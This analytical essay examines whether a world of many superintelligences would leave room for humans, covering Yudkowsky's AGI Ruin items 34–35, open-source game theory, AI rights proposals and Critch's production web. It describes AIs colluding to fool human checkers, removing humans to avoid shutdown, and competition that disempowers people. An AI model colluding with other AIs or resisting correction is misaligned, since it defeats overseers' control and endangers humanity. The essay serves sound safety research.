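# Whether a world of many superintelligences would leave room for humans

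## The claim that AIs would cooperate with each other and leave humans out

A multipolar world is one in which several AIs, or several powers equipped with AI, are comparably strong. In a unipolar world, one power dominates the rest. The difference matters most for superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A lone superintelligence with bad aims would face no rival able to stop it. Some people therefore hope for many superintelligences, expecting that each would have reason to resist a takeover by any other and that humans could live safely as long as the rivalry lasted.

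Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks it is a mistake to hope that a world of many superintelligences would leave room for humans. His "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", published in June 2022, lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. In item 34, he argues that a group of superintelligences would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

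The leading developers are now close enough together to make a world of several strong AIs plausible. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and that Google's Gemini was closer to the top than at any time since February. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI led the index in November. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the standard of a human employee on tasks from Epoch's own work, so they are still well short of superintelligence.

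### The hope of checks and balances

*Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book by Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine L. Peterson, sets out at length the hope that humans and AIs might cooperate voluntarily. Duettmann (2024) later reissued it in simplified form and connected it with d/acc, a movement that favours building defensive technologies. The three writers see civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, because markets and institutions solve problems that no single member could, without anyone having to choose one goal for the whole. They would like AIs to join this arrangement as new players.

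*Welcome New Players*, the book's chapter on AI, takes the US Constitution as its model. The framers gave each official as little power as the job required and set institutions against each other, accepting a slower government in order to avoid tyranny. Such a design is appealing for AI because it does not need good rulers. Nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the right goals, and people have never agreed on what the right goals are. But if an AI can get resources only by trading for them, it does little harm by seeking more. Each AI would be a small player among many, and would have its own reason to uphold the rules, because the rules let it draw on everyone else's work.

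The chapter also argues against aiming for a single dominant AI, however benevolent. If a nuclear-armed government believes a rival will soon have an AI capable of taking over the world, it has a reason to attack first, even if such an AI is impossible to build. Governments would not have this reason if nobody expected a takeover.

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in support, but his version of the hope assumes that most of the AIs would be well disposed towards people. He says that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that a great many AIs would likewise work to stop the occasional bad actor. The constitutional version is more ambitious, because it is supposed to work among AIs with almost any goals. Yudkowsky's item threatens this version rather than Altman's, because a group of superintelligences that mostly valued human life could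 include humans in whatever they agreed.

The book itself warns that voluntary dealing could break down if one entity grew so large that the rest of the world was not much bigger. It also notes that AIs might inspect each other's source code, make binding commitments on that basis, and so cooperate better than humans can. Together, these warnings come close to Yudkowsky's position, because twenty AIs with unbreakable commitments to each other would, for humans, amount to one very large entity. The branches of a human government rarely combine so completely, because politicians who conspire have to worry that a partner will talk or back out, and they still need voters, taxpayers and soldiers. It is hard to say how much of the Constitution's success comes from its design and how much from these limits on the people who operate it.

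### What item 34 says and what it assumes

A utility function represents what an agent is trying to bring about by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If an AI's function gives 10 to a world full of paperclips, 3 to a world half full of them and 0 to a world with none, the AI will try to fill the world with paperclips, but will accept a half-full world over one with none. Superintelligences with different utility functions want different worlds, so one might expect them to be rivals.

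An equilibrium is a situation in which no party would do better by changing only its own behaviour. Driving on the right is an equilibrium in France, since a driver who switched sides alone would crash. Driving on the left would also be an equilibrium if everyone did it. Because there may be many equilibria, the fact that an outcome is one of them is a fairly weak point in its favour.

In this item, Yudkowsky claims that humans cannot participate in coordination schemes between superintelligences, partly because they cannot reason reliably about the code of such systems. He also claims that if there were twenty superintelligences with different utility functions, plus humanity, the "natural and obvious equilibrium" would be that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". Twenty-one parties could settle into many other arrangements, and he gives very little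 argument for why they would end up in this one.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the whole list in *On AGI Ruin* (2022). He agreed with this item and dismissed as nonsense the idea that AIs would protect humans because they want the rule of law. But he was already convinced, and he thought the item would not persuade anyone who wasn't. He thought that this item, unlike many of the others, should have been longer.

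Spelled out, the argument seems to need four premises:

1. The AIs can make agreements with each other that each of them can rely on.
2. Humans cannot take part in those agreements, because they cannot reason reliably about the AIs' code.
3. The AIs gain by leaving humans out.
4. None of the AIs cares enough about humans to bring them in anyway.

Yudkowsky states the premise about human participation outright. The equilibrium he describes implies reliable agreements and a gain from exclusion. The premise about caring is not in the item, although he spends most of the rest of the list arguing that developers do not know how to make an AI care about people.

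In item 35, which concerns plans to play AIs off against each other, he argues more fully that AIs could make reliable agreements. Humans ask one AI to design a molecular machine and another to check the design for danger. Unknown to them, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants paperclips. Their goals conflict, so the check looks sound. But the designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify that commitment by examining how the designer works, it does better by approving the design, and the humans see only that the design passed. Mowshowitz accepted this too, but considered such collusion probable rather than automatic.

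The example depends heavily on verification. The checker must know that the code it has examined is the code the designer will run, and it must be able to predict what that code will do many years later, when the universe is divided. Current AI systems consist of enormous arrays of numbers that their own developers cannot read well. Perhaps superintelligences could read each other's arrays, or build new systems whose commitments are easy to read, but this is a substantive assumption that does not follow from their intelligence.

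Yudkowsky's stated reason why humans would be excluded also applies only to agreements that rest on mutual inspection of code. People routinely make agreements with parties whose minds they cannot inspect, relying on courts, deposits and reputation. Yudkowsky has since given a fuller explanation of why humans would be excluded from these other kinds of agreement.

Whether the twenty AIs would care about humans depends a good deal on whose goals they have. A developer might achieve one-to-one alignment, meaning each AI does what its own user or owner wants, whatever the effect on others. Twenty AIs aligned this way would represent at least twenty owners in any agreement. How everyone else fared would depend on how those owners felt about them. One-to-one alignment would therefore defeat item 34 as Yudkowsky wrote it, because some humans would be represented, but it wouldn't do much for a person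 who owns no powerful AI.

### A division among twenty AIs

Hypothetical numbers help show how strong the incentive to exclude humans would be. Suppose twenty equally powerful AIs divide all available resources equally, so that each gets 5%. If humanity joins as an equal twenty-first party, each share falls to about 4.76%. Each AI loses nearly a twentieth of its share, which is a considerable amount to give up for something it does not value.

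If humanity gets 0.1% and 20 AIs split the rest equally, each AI holds 4.995%, which is a thousandth less than the 5% it would hold if humanity got nothing.

The AIs gain by excluding humans, but they would lose little by leaving them a 0.1% share. An AI that places no value on humans will still keep that share, because it gains nothing by giving it up. An AI that cares slightly about human survival may well give it up. It wouldn't need to persuade the others to contribute, because one of the twenty AIs could provide the whole 0.1% from its own 5% and keep 4.9%.

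This would only work if the other nineteen left the humans alone. If one of them wanted the humans' portion and was prepared to fight for it, the protector would have to value humans more than it feared the fight. A mild preference is enough for it to spend a fiftieth of its wealth on humans, but fighting for them would take a good deal more, which it may not have.

How well people could live on 0.1% depends on the size of the total. If the AIs made the world economy a thousand times larger, 0.1% would equal everything humanity produces today. In some cases people would need far less. In his later essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky considers AIs that surround the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap large enough for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce their income by about 4.5 parts in ten billion, roughly two million times less than the 0.1%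 in the example.

Yudkowsky cites the figure to argue that it doesn't help. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Arnault will not send $77.18 to a stranger who asks for it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AIs will spare humanity just because doing so would take so little of their resources. It is a weaker reply to the view that AIs might care a little about people, because rich people do give much larger fractions of their wealth to causes they care about a little. The disagreement is then about whether AIs would care at all, which the size of the fraction cannot settle.

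The division also depends on the AIs being able to do without humans, and at first they could not. People run the power stations and build the chip factories. As long as they do, the AIs would lose far more by leaving humans out than the twentieth of their holdings that they stood to save. Exclusion might not benefit the AIs for years, but it could begin to once machines can maintain and replace themselves. An optimist may answer, with some justification, that by then the AIs would have long experience of living under human law, and that established rules are hard to change even when individuals would prefer different ones. But those rules would have developed while humans had something to bargain with, and AIs able to negotiate among themselves could keep the parts of the law useful to them and drop the protections for people.

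### Losing out with and without an agreement

In Yudkowsky's item, the twenty AIs settle their differences and agree to divide the future among themselves, leaving no place for humanity. They could do this without hating anyone, simply because they had other uses for the land and energy that people depend on.

Humans could also lose out if the AIs never agreed on anything. Suppose twenty companies, each run by an AI, compete for customers. Those that keep human staff when machines are cheaper, or spend money keeping their factories safe for people nearby, lose customers to those that don't. None of the AIs has to want humans gone. Some may regret what is happening, but if they act on that regret, their companies shrink. The 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" concerns dangers of this kind, as does Andrew Critch's work on robust agent-agnostic processes, which keep going whichever agents carry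 out their steps.

Evidence against one of these dangers can easily be evidence for the other. If superintelligences could not verify each other's commitments, the exclusive pact of item 34 would be much less likely. But the companies in the second story would be worse off, because they too could not trust a promise to stop competing in ways that harm people. Similarly, measures to prevent AIs from colluding could break up a conspiracy against humans, but they could also block a binding agreement that might restrain destructive competition.

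## Whether humans could join agreements among AIs

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to leave humans out of their agreements because humans cannot reason reliably about the AIs' code. He has worked on a branch of game theory in which the players are computer programs that read each other's code before they act. This branch shows most clearly what a player loses when it cannot read the others or they cannot read it.

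### Programs that can read each other

Two people agree on a sale, but no court will enforce it. The buyer decides whether to pay and the seller decides whether to deliver, each without knowing what the other will do. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the four possible outcomes these values:

| | Seller delivers | Seller keeps the goods |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 3 each | buyer 0, seller 5 |
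| Buyer keeps the money | buyer 5, seller 0 | 1 each |

If the seller delivers, the buyer gets 5 by not paying and 3 by paying. If the seller doesn't deliver, the buyer gets 1 by not paying and 0 by paying. Either way, the buyer does better by not paying, and the seller likewise does better by not delivering. Game theorists call these choices defecting. If both defect, they get 1 each, but if both had cooperated, they would have gotten 3 each. A game with this structure is a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is one-shot if the players will never meet again, so that neither can punish the other later.

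In an open-source game, each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing only its own program. A pair of programs that always defect is one such equilibrium, but there are better ones. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. A player who replaced one of them with any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so the two CliqueBots are in program equilibrium.

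However, CliqueBot is fragile. If two programmers write the same rule in different languages, their programs will defect against each other. Twenty AIs from different developers would therefore be unable to use it to cooperate.

Barasz, Yudkowsky and their colleagues wanted programs that could cooperate with unfamiliar opponents. A program could run its opponent's code to see what it will do, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation finishes. Their FairBot instead searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

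Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. This is hard to guess, since each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and so it looks as if neither could go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he has seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists consider the question, and that all of them got it wrong at first.

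Löb's theorem concerns proof systems that can describe their own proofs, as standard arithmetic can. Suppose such a system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof in the system, then the statement is true. The system can then prove the statement itself. It can therefore prove this kind of claim about its own proofs only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is odd, because one would expect a sound system to be able to do so for every statement.

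For two FairBots, the argument runs as follows:

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 will, and FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 will. This is clear from their code.
2. A proof of the statement "both FairBots cooperate" would provide a proof about each of them.
3. If that statement had a proof, each FairBot would therefore have the proof it needs, and both would cooperate. So if the statement has a proof, it is true.
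4. The proof system can carry out all of this reasoning itself. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

No similar argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot looks for proofs of cooperation and defects only when it finds none. The two programs also don't need to be copies of each other. FairBots written in different programming languages will cooperate, and so will some that use different proof systems.

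These FairBots can search for proofs forever, which no real computer can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that stop searching once proofs exceed a certain length. Two such FairBots defect if the limit is too low but cooperate if it is high enough, even when they have different limits and different code.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For the second proof it uses a slightly stronger proof system, without which two PrudentBots would fail to cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, but defects against any program that always cooperates.

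### A human among the programs

None of these theorems is about people, but a human playing against the programs would have no source code to give them. FairBot would find no proof that the human would cooperate, so it would defect, however honest the human was.

Superintelligences might make up for being unable to read humans directly by learning to predict them extremely well. FairBot would then cooperate with a human who was sure to cooperate. PrudentBot would also need to know that the human would refuse to cooperate with a cheat, which the human could do only by recognising the cheat in advance. People who cannot tell which AIs will keep a bargain must either trust them all, in which case PrudentBot exploits them, or trust none, in which case there is no bargain. Humans' inability to read AIs may therefore be a bigger obstacle to agreements than AIs' inability to read humans.

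Toy programs are weak evidence for this conclusion. They choose once between two actions, and they know that the code they have read is the code that will run. FairBot demands proof, but a real AI might settle for strong evidence, which people can often supply. Barasz and colleagues also found no single best program, and ran into several obstacles in defining "best". So superintelligences may not all converge on something like PrudentBot, or even on programs that cooperate with each other. The theorems support the premise that AIs could make reliable agreements, but they don't settle whether humans could make agreements with AIs in some other way.

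### Yudkowsky's exchange with Drexler

Yudkowsky explained more fully why he expected humans to be excluded in an online discussion with Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his books on nanotechnology. Drexler had proposed that people could safely use several systems with superintelligent abilities by taking steps to prevent them from colluding. Yudkowsky replied that if twenty entities much smarter than you would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think you can get them to defect.

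Another participant objected that AIs with unrelated goals would have no more reason to cooperate with each other than with humans. Yudkowsky answered that AIs can gain by cooperating without sharing any values, unless their goals are exact opposites or something similarly exotic. But each must be able to model the various ways the others might be thinking, so that it can cooperate when they seem likely enough to do the same. He argued that humans cannot model superintelligences well enough to take part. If they could, he said, they would not need an elaborate arrangement of many AIs, because they could negotiate with a single one or build one that they knew would cooperate.

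This explanation requires only good predictions, not proofs. But like item 34, it leaves out agreements backed by courts or deposits.

Drexler said that dismissing promising approaches requires something like a theorem. Yudkowsky told him not to expect a formal proof. He conceded that some possible sets of twenty superintelligences include one that would defect against the others, and that in other sets all twenty have humane values and cooperate with humanity. He thought the harder question was which of these sets developers could produce with current training methods before it was too late.

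Drexler's standard seems too high, since hardly any claim about how future AIs will behave, including his own hopeful ones, comes with a theorem. But Yudkowsky's concession matters, because if the outcome depends on which AIs developers manage to build, item 34 adds less to his list than it first appears to. Item 34 relies heavily on his separate claim that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and anyone more hopeful about solving that problem should be more hopeful about a world of many AIs.

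### Whether rival AIs have anything to agree on

The participant who had objected to Yudkowsky went further and argued that two AIs with different long-term plans for the universe are in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. If so, no deal could benefit both AIs, and an alliance between them would last only until one was strong enough to destroy the other.

Suppose two AIs are competing for the universe, and each scores 1 if it gets the universe and 0 if it doesn't. Their scores add up to 1 if either AI wins but 0 if humans shut both down, so the game is not constant-sum. Each AI would prefer an even chance of getting the universe, worth 0.5, to being shut down, so they could agree to remove the humans and then toss a coin to decide the winner.

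The participant thought it very unlikely that both AIs would lose. If they can't both lose, and each values resources in proportion to their quantity, the game becomes nearly constant-sum, though a war would still waste resources that the winner could have used. If the AIs cared more about the first half of the universe than the second, both would rather share it than gamble on getting all of it.

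Rival AIs would usually have something to agree on, but so would an AI and humanity. A weaker AI that expected to lose to a stronger one might do better by siding with humans, if they had anything useful to contribute. The participant considered this kind of alliance just as likely as two AIs joining forces against humanity. Payoffs alone don't determine who would ally with whom, so Yudkowsky's argument also depends on his claim that AIs can model each other and humans cannot model them.

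### Partly aligned AIs as allies and representatives

The same participant expected the alliances to favour humans. Among twenty AIs, some would probably care about people at least a little, and they could find each other if they could verify each other's goals. Their flaws might also cancel out. If one AI wanted to preserve humans but abolish pleasure, and another wanted to preserve humans and increase their pleasure, they could compromise by preserving humans and leaving pleasure alone. The participant thought AIs united only by opposition to this group would be poorer allies, like the Axis powers.

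The flaws will cancel out only if they are different. Developers train their AIs with much the same data and methods, so several AIs might well share a flaw, and a compromise between them would preserve it.

The friendly AIs would also need to be strong enough to protect humans, though they might not need to be a majority. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a model in which two sides compare what they could get from a deal with what they could expect from a war that destroys part of what they are fighting over. He applies it to humans and AIs, but it also works for two groups of AIs. For example, five of twenty equally strong AIs might defend humans, while the other fifteen hold 75% of all resources. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything and the fifteen had a 75% chance of winning, they could expect to end up with 60% of the original resources, so they would do better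 to keep the peace. To gain from a war, they would need about a 94% chance of winning.

The fifteen could also try to bribe the five to abandon humanity, but they would offer no more than the humans' share was worth to them, which could be very little. The five would have to value human survival more than the bribe, and enough to make their threat to fight believable. The coalition reply is therefore fairly plausible if several AIs are partly aligned, but it fails if none are.

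An aligned AI might also solve the problem of reading code. It could examine the other AIs, let them examine it, and negotiate on behalf of humans, who would then need to understand only their own representative. But humans don't know how to understand even that one AI. In Yudkowsky's item 35, the humans trusted their checker, and it betrayed them. A reliable representative would have to share the goals of the people it represented. Yudkowsky's remark that people could simply build an AI that cooperates has some merit if they are able to build such a representative.

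Still, making one of twenty AIs trustworthy is a more modest goal than making all twenty trustworthy. A single aligned AI would give at least its owners a voice, even if developers had failed to align the other nineteen. It would have to control something the other AIs wanted and be willing to withhold it. PrudentBot defects against programs that always cooperate, which suggests that an AI trained never to refuse anyone would negotiate poorly.

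### Trade under human law

Courts let people trade without being able to read each other's minds. In the sale described earlier, cheating is no longer profitable once the cheat has to compensate the victim. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that AIs and humans can trade with the same legal protection. They hope this would keep humans safe even from AIs whose goals conflict with human goals.

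AIs are currently property, and an owner can delete or retrain one that has the wrong goals. An AI capable of resisting therefore has a reason to disable humanity first, and people who understand this have a reason to attack before it can. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so this is another Prisoner's Dilemma and both attack.

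A contract not to attack would be useless, because no court would survive an attack to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, each side will have gained 5,001 after 1,667 deals, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

This calculation gives later deals the same weight as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more deals were needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal counted for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, less than a successful attack would gain. The same is true if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance after each deal that trade will end for good. Salib and Goldstein point out that the numbers are illustrative,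 but the argument depends heavily on trade remaining worthwhile for a long time.

Granting AIs rights would not guarantee peace between them and humans. In Salib and Goldstein's model, a side that expects an attack gets a payoff of 1,000 if it also attacks and nothing if it keeps trading, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. They therefore favour granting rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that humans intend to trade.

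But superintelligences might not want anything that humans can sell. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she comes out ahead by hiring a slower accountant for $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its machines and save its chips for work it valued more. But if it were short of energy instead, it would have a reason to take the energy that keeps people alive.

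Salib and Goldstein accept that the gains from trade could one day disappear, and that AI rights would then protect nobody. They also accept that rights would make no difference to an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity while losing almost nothing. They think an AI could be far more capable than humans without being that powerful, but twenty superintelligences working together might well be.

Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AIs as a single player, so it leaves out rivalry between them. Rivalry might help humans, who could sell to whichever AI paid most. But Salib and Goldstein warn that AIs able to coordinate easily with many copies of themselves could undo the incentives that AI rights are supposed to create. Trade is therefore a better reply to the claim that humans have no way to bargain with AIs than to the claim that AIs would act together.

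### Promises between unequal and changing powers

A deal that would benefit both sides now may still fail because one side expects to become much stronger. Goldstein considers this a major obstacle to peace between humans and AIs that are roughly as powerful as humans.

Suppose humans would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, and that war would destroy a fifth of all resources and leave the rest to the winner. Humans could expect 56% of the resources from a war and AIs 24%, so both would prefer a deal that gave humans 65% and AIs 35%. If the humans' chance of winning later fell to 20%, they could expect only 16% from a war. The AIs could then demand new terms, and humans would have to accept almost anything above 16%. If humans foresee this, they have a reason to attack while they are still likely to win. If the AIs foresee the attack, they have a reason to strike first.

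Goldstein expects AI power to grow quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps, especially if AIs help build their successors. Some of the most useful promises would also shift the balance of power. For example, an AI that accepted an off-switch would immediately become weaker, and would then have to trust humans not to demand further concessions.

Salib and Goldstein think that trade can overcome this problem because it makes both sides richer. Trade does give the stronger side something to lose by attacking, but a stronger side also has less to fear from a war, and AIs could use their earnings to become stronger still. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and fine those that did, which would work only while humans could collect the fines.

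Power would shift among the AIs too, and an AI about to overtake the rest would have the same trouble making its promises believable. But if the AIs could read each other's code, each could write its promise into the programs controlling its future versions, and the others could check that it was there. Humans would need cruder methods. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, which would hurt the AIs much more than it hurt people. Neither method requires anyone to understand how a superintelligence thinks, but humans would have to set up either one while they were still strong enough to insist on it.

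## How competition could push humans out without any agreement among AIs

Competition could leave humans with nothing even if no AIs agreed to exclude them. Andrew Critch described this danger in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

Critch's example of a RAAP is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people can lead at different moments, and the group still arrives. It may be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by holding that friend back. He suspects that fixing or shutting down one AI company might likewise be harder and less useful than changing the conditions under which they all compete.

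### The production web

In Critch's main story, software companies sell an AI assistant that studies a business and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the assistant can do nearly all of their work. Companies that keep slower human managers fall behind, so automation spreads through almost every industry, and some companies automate even the chief executive's job.

The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they trade more and more with each other. Mining, construction and power companies, together with robot factories that can build almost anything, become a network that needs nothing from outside, which Critch calls the production web. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced most of the companies' workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the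 records that would have shown them what the companies were doing.

Few people object at first, because the web sells them plenty of cheap goods. The cheap goods also make the companies hard to challenge in court, since judges in competition cases mainly consider whether consumers are worse off. By the time everyone realises that the companies are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so the companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

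Critch then changes the details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Each version ends the same way because the pressure to automate doesn't depend on the order of events. If a machine can do a job faster or at lower cost than people can, a company can gain on its rivals by automating that job, and if it doesn't, another company can.

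A reviewer who admired the post thought it overestimated how efficient markets are. Large companies can be wasteful for years, and customers may turn against those that replace their staff. This could considerably slow the replacement of humans and give people time to change the rules. It would be less likely to stop it, because keeping human staff would become a greater disadvantage as the machines improved.

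In the fastest version of the story, three AI-run organisations are covering the Earth with factories, and they agree to divide the planet into three sectors to avoid a war, much as Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences would. Competition and collusion could therefore happen together.

### Whether an aligned company would harm its owners

In the discussion that followed, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how any of this could happen if each company's AI was aligned with its shareholders. He argued that such a company would automate and trade as much as the others, but would use the proceeds for what its shareholders wanted. If oxygen were running short, it would put as much effort into securing oxygen as other companies put into building factories. Its AI chief executive would also warn the board where things were heading. Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher,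 both concluded that the AIs in the story were simply misaligned.

Critch answered that the boards would give up control themselves. At first, a company's AI would regularly meet with the board to check the AI's decisions. The meetings would make the company slower than its rivals, so the board would ask for fewer, even if the AI warned that its decisions would drift from what the board wanted. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards would fail to arrange it, partly because of antitrust law.

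Christiano considered it a central example of misalignment for an AI to keep its owners happy from day to day while knowingly bringing about their deaths. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. An AI that preserved 99.99% of what its owners valued in each decision would seem excellent, but if the losses compounded, practically nothing would remain after a million decisions.

Christiano seems right about the original story, since an AI that shared its owners' aims would not keep expanding a factory that was suffocating them. Critch's revised story is more plausible, but its AIs become less aligned as competition intensifies. The revised story is therefore a good reason to doubt that companies will insist on well-aligned AI, but a much weaker reason to think that well-aligned AI would be dangerous.

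A lot also depends on what a company's AI is aligned with. Another participant pointed out that people can own shares in a company that poisons them, and lose more from the poison than they gain from the shares. An AI that served the shareholders' overall interests would stop the poisoning, but one that served the share price, which is much easier to measure, might not.

### What it costs to care about people

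Christiano also argued that caring about people takes too little of a group's income to make it lose to its competitors. In his example, investors on average save and reinvest 99% of their income, while a group that cares about human welfare saves 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

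If growth is continuous and returns are equal, the group's share falls less, by 31%. Each fortune grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, so while the average fortune multiplies by 10,000, the group's multiplies by 10,000 to the power 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900. That leaves the group with 69% of its original share.

If everyone instead invests in rounds, and the group reinvests 95% of its holdings after each round while everyone else reinvests 99%, the group's share shrinks by about 4% a round and halves after about 17 rounds. In both cases, the group ends up thousands of times richer than when it started.

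The calculation is reassuring only if caring about people takes only a few per cent of a group's resources. With continuous growth, a group that saved 50% would keep about 1% of its original share, although it would still be a hundred times richer than when it started. A company that grew four-fifths as fast as its rivals, perhaps because it kept stopping to consult its board, would lose about 84% of its share over the same period.

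Critch worried mainly about this second kind of burden. Christiano answered that a well-aligned AI would not need constant supervision. If he is right, looking after people takes few resources once alignment is good, but could take a ruinous amount if it is poor. He also thought that people who saved less had more to fear from war or insecure property rights than from others' wealth slowly outgrowing theirs.

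### Whether governments could stop the race

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, doubted that governments would let companies destroy the world. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about two-fifths of the world's output and had an even larger share of its AI and computing industries. Such powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries over dangers far less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that unrestrained competition would kill them and everyone else. These governments would be few enough to reach an agreement, and rich enough to grow more slowly and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman granted that this could change if AI allowed small companies or countries to catch up with the great powers before anyone could block them.

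Critch was less confident, giving at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would each keep giving up control over their technology until humans died out against their will. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover at no more than about 3%. These were his personal judgements in 2021, and he said both had fallen considerably over the previous three years. They mainly show which danger he considered greater.

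When Christiano asked what advantage could drive such a race, Critch described two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares mostly about efficiency and power forms within one of them, and its AIs do what it wants. Each of its steps is too small to alarm the leaders of either culture, but over time the subculture makes its parent culture more productive than the other. The second culture feels threatened, and its easiest way to catch up is to tolerate a similar subculture. Eventually the power-seekers dominate both cultures, and then they may lose control too.

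Christiano objected that people who care about human welfare can also invest in gaining influence, so it wasn't clear why power-seekers would gain more of it. Critch suggested that simple goals, such as maximising production, are easier to cooperate on than complicated ones. Christiano replied that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose business, and that competition should weed out such generosity.

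Critch never fully explained where the initial advantage would come from, but his story may not need much of one. Production is easier to measure and reward than human welfare, and a government that rewards production could strengthen the subculture without meaning to.

An honest AI adviser should notice a slow loss of human influence even if leaders did not. Shulman expected leaders to respond as they have to the threat of nuclear war, rather than as slowly as they have to climate change. That seems reasonable for a danger that would clearly kill them. But a slow loss of influence is more like climate change, because the harm builds gradually and the people best placed to stop it may be benefiting from it.

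### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the argument from companies to culture and government. They released the paper in January 2025, and Kulveit and colleagues published a shorter version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
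2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also simply because the systems need their labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AIs may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
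6. If enough of them fail, humans will lose control of resources and events, and perhaps the means to stay alive.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share at about 60%, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a customer's coffee because they want wages, and the customer can pay for it because he earns wages too. If AIs did all the work, the wages would stop, and most customers would lose the money that now lets them influence what companies make.

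Culture has also depended on people, so a belief that destroyed the communities holding it usually disappeared with them. If AIs could create ideas and pass them on to each other, a harmful idea could outlive its human followers.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, so good institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' taxes less. But the comparison with a fully automated state is inexact, because Norway still needed people to run the country.

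Using one of these systems to correct another could reduce people's influence over the first. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would solve the economic problem but make people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. The government could also protect culture by controlling what AIs publish, but officials would then have more power over what voters hear.

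Companies would use their profits to influence politics and culture, as tobacco companies did for decades. Corporate influence has limits, since many governments eventually restricted smoking, but they did so while voters still had considerable economic power.

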